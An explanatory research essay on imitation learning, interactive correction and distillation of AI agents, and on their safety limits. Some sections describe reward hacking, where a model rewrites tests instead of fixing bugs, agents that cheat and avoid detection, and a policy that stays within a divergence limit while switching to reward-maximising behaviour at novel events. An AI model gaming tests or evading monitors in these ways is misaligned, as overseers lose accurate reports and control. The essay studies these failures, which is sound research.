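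Zhao and Yu's explanation is that a teacher can act well and still give poor scores, because it scores one token at a time without seeing how the run ends. Looking in one more cupboard is reasonable at any moment, so the teacher doesn't mark it down, but the student keeps looking until it runs out of turns. Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, then trained a copy of the teacher to give the resulting scores without seeing the takeover. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on the new scores completed 81.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.8% with ordinary distillation. Success in WebShop rose from 34.6% to 55.9%. Both methods trained the student on situations it had reached itself, so the gain came from better scoring of those situations.

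Corrections may therefore help partly by showing the student complete, efficient work, as well as by covering the situations its mistakes create. The MobileLLM-R2 comparison can't separate these effects, because a teacher that continues to the end provides both. The replays in ALFWorld are the clearest evidence that unrepaired mistakes cause failures, but they come from a simple game in which a program can supply the right answer.

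Self-delusion remains largely untested. In the trials by Lauffer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the teacher sees the same history as the student, so it has no hidden knowledge that its actions could reveal. PivotOPD's teacher does have hidden knowledge, because it has read the whole run and its outcome before it names a better action. A student that learns to go straight to the right cupboard without having seen inside could become too confident in its own guesses, but He and colleagues did not measure this.

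The student models in these trials had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the best of them solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified. The best current agents score far higher and have usually had much more reinforcement learning on their own attempts. They may have less to gain from corrections, and stronger models to correct them are harder to find.

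## The safety limits of interactive correction

Corrected models complete more tasks, but that doesn't make them safe. Correction deals with mistakes that a model has already made and survived, and it needs someone who can recognize them and knows what to do instead.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

DAgger trains a learner on the expert's answers in situations the learner has reached, so it can't teach a car how to avoid a crash from the edge of an embankment until a car has been there. If going over the edge can't be undone, the learner gets no chance to apply the expert's answer.

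In the five-minute drive, T = 3,000. Suppose the learner chooses differently from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, so ε = 0.0001. If the expert can repair any wrong action within five steps, u = 5 and DAgger's bound on extra cost is uTε = 1.5. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole trip, u rises to T and the bound becomes 3,000 × 3,000 × 0.0001 = 900, which is the T²ε bound for plain behavior cloning.

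The bound is pessimistic because u is set by the worst possible error, however rare. Suppose that 99 of every 100 wrong actions lose five steps and the other loses 3,000. The average error then loses about 35 steps, and the expected loss per trip is about 10.5 steps. The 1% of errors that can't be undone account for 86% of that loss. A developer who measures only the overall error rate could halve it by preventing only recoverable errors, and most of the expected loss would remain.

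Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier guarantees for imitation learning, including DAgger's, assume that the environment restarts. This assumption holds for a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash, but not for one with a single car. Their other example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulator could anticipate what every client will need.

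The learner can make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, if a good one exists. Developers can also construct bad situations, as Pomerleau did by shifting camera images. Both methods cover only the hazards that somebody thought to include.

### Who decides on a takeover

An expert who takes control before a mistake has an effect can prevent damage as well as provide a correction. This requires a person or system to decide when to hand over control.

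In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, a human supervisor watches the learner and takes over when it seems about to go wrong. HG-DAgger drove better than behavioral cloning or ordinary DAgger, both in a simulator and on a real car. In SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, a second model predicts how far the learner's action will be from the expert's and hands control to the expert if the difference is too large. This reduced the number of answers needed from the expert in a racing simulator. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, hands control to the supervisor when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot's estimated chance of success is low, and adjusts its thresholds to how often the supervisor is willing to step in.

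Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe two further variations. Menda and colleagues let the expert act when several copies of the learner disagree, or when the learner's action differs too much from the expert's. This made the learner more robust but required many more queries. Under another rule, the expert stays in control until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, so the expert is interrupted less often but helps more in total. All the experiments with these automatic rules used environments that restart.

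A human supervisor reacts too late to correct some mistakes. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and grab the wheel, a car that makes ten decisions a second will make 15 more in that time, and at 50 kilometers per hour it will travel about 21 meters. The corrections also leave out mistakes the supervisor never notices, so the learner may repeat them.

An automatic rule has to find rare dangerous actions among many safe ones. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the rule catches 99% of these but also interrupts 1% of the safe actions. On a five-minute drive with 3,000 actions, it would hand over control unnecessarily about 30 times, and it would still miss a dangerous action about once every 333 drives. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

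Rules based on the learner's own uncertainty can also fail when the model is confident but wrong. The language model that He and colleagues tested in ALFWorld was almost certain of its pivotal mistakes, so requesting help only when it was uncertain would have missed most of them. The random takeovers that Lauffer and colleagues used are adequate for collecting training data, but they wouldn't stop a particular harmful action.

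### Teachers who know more than their students

Interactive correction requires an available and competent corrector, but it can still fail if the corrector knows something the learner can't observe. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from one of two rooms. Looking through a window first takes one step, and entering the wrong room wastes ten. A teacher who knows where the cup is goes straight there without looking. The robot sees the teacher go left in half the runs and right in the other half, so its best imitation is to choose at random, which wastes five steps on average. Asking the teacher for corrections doesn't help, because at the window the teacher still says "left" or "right" and never "look first".

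*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher inimitable, because the student can learn only the average of its actions. *Racing the Clock* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that search buildings for objects. An expert that knows where every object is plans routes to objects the student hasn't seen. The paper instead proposes an expert that ignores the contents of rooms until the search reveals them, so it has to explore as the student does.

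*RAIL* (2026) directly tests how much the extra information matters. Cloning, DAgger and two other methods all failed in environments where the teacher saw more than the student. In repeat training runs where both had the same information, all four methods equaled or came close to the teacher's performance. The simplest remedy is therefore to hide from the teacher whatever the student can't observe, and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes a way to do this automatically. However, this makes the teacher weaker, because the extra information helps it learn faster and perform better.

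Developers of language models often give the teacher extra information on purpose. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes *on-policy self-distillation*, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student is given only a problem, while the teacher is usually also given a verified solution and scores the student's text token by token. One set of prompts in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) instructs the teacher to understand the reference solution and then derive the answer in its own words. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) says the method is popular partly because it needs no stronger model.

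A model that has been given the solution is unlikely to write "wait, let me check that". If it gives such phrases low scores, the student learns to write with the same confidence even though it doesn't have the solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing too many expressions of uncertainty can seriously harm reasoning, even if all the training examples reach the right answer.

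*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) isolated the effect of removing expressions of doubt. The researchers trained each of five models on 800 of its own correct solutions, written without such expressions. All five then scored lower on a 30-problem mathematics competition. The strongest fell from 80% to 43.3%, and a smaller one from 50% to 30%. The training involved no better-informed teacher, so the test shows that losing these expressions is harmful, but not that such a teacher caused the loss in other studies.

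The harm may appear late in training. *DOPD* (2026) gave extra information to the teacher alone, to the student alone, or to both. When only one had it, performance improved slightly at first and later declined, while the student's choices lost much of their variety. A developer who stopped the trial early would have seen only the improvement.

These results fit the idea that students act as if they shared the teacher's knowledge, but the studies measured accuracy and expressions of doubt, not what the student took to be true. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites another explanation for failures in mathematics, in which the student learns an average of teachers that each had a different solution. The robot at the two doors had the same problem, which can occur without self-delusion. Either way, the risk depends on the kind of information the teacher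 has. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student then can't reconstruct what the teacher knew.

### Rewards and shortcuts

Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher and can repair self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence, but it also removes a restraint on cheating. A model that imitates careful programmers has few examples of cheating to copy. If it is instead rewarded whenever its code passes the tests, it can earn the reward by fixing the bug or by changing the tests.

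Suppose a model changes the tests in one attempt out of a thousand and otherwise tries to fix the bug. Its real fixes pass 20% of the time, and changing the tests always works. If the developer retrains the model on its successes, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.2 = 5. After five rounds, the model cheats in about 76% of its attempts. The same procedure taught the card player to open with a diamond, because it strengthens any behavior that leads to a win, whether or not the developer wanted it.

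*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) lists milder and more serious cases, including simulated humanoids that used bizarre movements to earn rewards for walking and policies that exploited errors in their simulator. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, discusses incidents in which current agents also cheated on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

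These incidents don't show how much of the cheating comes from rewards, because developers also train such agents in several other ways. To measure this, researchers could plant the same loophole in every task, then train some copies of one model on an expert's corrections and others on a reward that the loophole also satisfies.

### Leaving the faults in

Repairing a model's faults also makes it a more capable agent, which may be undesirable if its goals are wrong or its user is malicious. Douglas and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might keep self-delusion and incoherence as a form of control. Developers would design the training data so that the model simulates powerful agents that are mistaken about what they can influence or which long plans they could carry out.

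The same results give reasons to doubt this limit, because both faults tend to fade when a model trains further on its own attempts. Most assistants receive such training because it makes them useful. Someone who obtained the model's weights could also add this training later, so the limit would be easy to remove.

A deluded agent isn't necessarily cautious. In another example, a model learns from the records of a stock trader who knows whether a price will rise or fall. Every trade in the records makes a profit, so the model predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. If it trades with real money, it is wrong half the time and has no reason to limit its bets. A car that treats its own failure to brake as evidence of a clear road is similarly dangerous.

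The faults may also do little to limit capability. In the padlock game, further training removed most of the model's false confidence but raised its success rate by less than one percentage point. Incoherence limited the card player more, because the best strategy required three good moves in a row. Incoherence might therefore hinder long plans, but nobody has shown that developers could keep it in a large model without damaging the model's useful abilities.

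### Imitators that ask for help

A safer way to limit an agent is to have it act only when it knows what the expert would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that does this in a single run without restarts. It starts with a list of policies that the expert might be following and gives each one a weight. At each step it works as follows:

1. It selects the policies whose weights are high enough to take seriously. A parameter, α, sets the cutoff, and a smaller α keeps more policies in the set.
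2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these policies gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the expert to act.
4. If the expert acts, it updates the weights.

Suppose two policies remain. One brakes with probability 0.9 and steers with probability 0.1, and the other brakes with probability 0.6 and steers with probability 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either policy assigns it, so it brakes 60% of the time, steers 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 30%. As the policies come to agree, it asks less often. Its own actions never change the policies' weights, so they aren't treated as evidence about how the expert behaves.

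If w is the initial weight of the expert's true policy, that policy stays in the selected set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the expert would, so an action the expert would never take has zero probability, even in a situation nobody has seen before. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rarer over time and that events the expert would almost never cause remain unlikely, and none of these results requires the learner to make a mistake first.

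In a test with 531,441 possible policies, the imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. Clients made requests in 37.5% of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of them. No client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

The proven limits are far weaker than this result. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the true policy stays in the set with a probability of at least 99%. But an imitator making ten decisions a second could ask the expert at every step for about 150 billion years without exceeding the theorem's limit on requests. The guarantee for unlikely events also tightens very slowly as those events become rarer under the expert.

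The most important assumption is realizability, which requires the expert's true policy to be on the list. A list of all computable policies would probably include it, but no computer could work through that list. Developers also have to choose α without knowing w. The results about unlikely events assume that the environment and the expert respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. An expert with private knowledge seems to violate this condition, because the expert's earlier actions reveal that knowledge and the imitator's don't. The expert also has to be available whenever the imitator asks, which is impractical if the car has half a second to decide.

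### Why staying close to a predictor may not be enough

Developers who train agents with rewards often add a penalty for departing from a *base model* that only predicts human text. The agent can then improve on human behavior, but it loses reward for actions people would be unlikely to take. The departure is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how strongly the agent's actions would indicate, on average, that they came from the agent and not from the base model.

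Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to the base model and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.5% because the model can't rule the action out. An agent that matches the base model, taking the action 0.5% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

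Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and favors those with shorter programs. For any explanation of how people behave, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that maximize the agent's reward. No existing record can distinguish the two, because their predictions have been identical so far. If the second explanation's program is 100 bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−100) of the first one's weight, however much data the predictor has seen.

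When the new event occurs, an agent can exploit this possibility by switching to the reward-maximizing behavior. The switch adds about 100 bits of divergence once, and continuing the behavior adds almost none. Over a million actions, that averages 0.0001 bits per action, so a developer who looked at the average might see nothing unusual. More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

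An experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only on prediction. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. A built-in limit kept its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say little or nothing, because an empty reply from the student reliably received a middling score. They used most of the permitted divergence to start the silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted that it would continue. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time.

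A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that would occur about once in 22,000 conversations under the base model. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The agent's behavior therefore probably differed more from that of real people than from the base model's predictions of them.

The experiment supports the idea that a reward can easily push a predictor into a simple pattern. It doesn't confirm the theorem, since Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence in a chat isn't a catastrophe. The final comparison also uses only six trained agents.

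Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base model. Because this imitator rarely gives an action more probability than the expert does, an agent that stays close to it also stays close to the expert. The agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and it may be unable to do much that people can't. There is also no practical way to build the imitator for large models. A group of models that vote might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

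### Predictors that don't act

These failures begin when someone carries out a model's predictions, so another option is to use the model only to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could help scientists choose hypotheses and experiments. It could also be a guardrail for a separate agent, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

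Published predictions can still affect the world, as an election forecast may affect the vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. Engineers turn a model of a driver into a self-driving car in the same way.

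Critics argue that this draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. The forum user raymond d questions whether a system that forms hypotheses about the world would lack awareness of its own situation, since a powerful one would probably form hypotheses about itself. In the same discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic describes a model that only rates chess moves. Calling its outputs "moves" instead of "ratings" makes it a chess player, although the model itself is unchanged.

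According to one reply in that discussion, a model is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards outcomes, measures them over long periods and gives it frequent feedback from the world. An agent trained for years to raise a company's share price would be at one end of this spectrum, and a model scored only on its answers would be near the other. People might still act on those answers, but training wouldn't have selected the answers for their effects. The critic accepts that the proposal reduces the risk but thinks developers could create an agent by accident as soon as the answers regularly affect the world. Another commenter points out that a predictor may need more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, which could cancel some of the benefit.

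Bengio has since moved closer to the critics on terminology. In an interview with Wiblin, he agreed that focusing on "non-agentic" predictors was not the best way to communicate the idea. LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, now describes agency on its *Research* page as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

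Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the proposal a more formal basis in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design changes the training data so that "Maxwell wrote this paper" becomes "this author claimed that Maxwell wrote this paper". The predictor assigns a separate probability to Maxwell having written it. Following Ortega and colleagues, the design also treats the predictor's own published predictions as interventions, so the predictor can forecast their effects without treating them as evidence about their usual causes. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release, which removes the direct incentive to make the world easier to predict.

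The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor despite these precautions. The limit is the largest share of predictors with the same training loss that are dangerous before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training rewards, but they do not measure either number for a real system.

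The paper lists requirements for converting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. Its safety result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hazards that the data fail to reveal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the broader concern that even a successful Scientist AI could lead to the same kinds of failure as agents.

The theorem also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. A company that wants a car driven or a bug fixed still needs an agent to do it, and a guardrail can only approve or block what that agent proposes. If the agent simply carries out the predictor's answers, the company has to show again that the agent behaves safely in the situations its own actions create.
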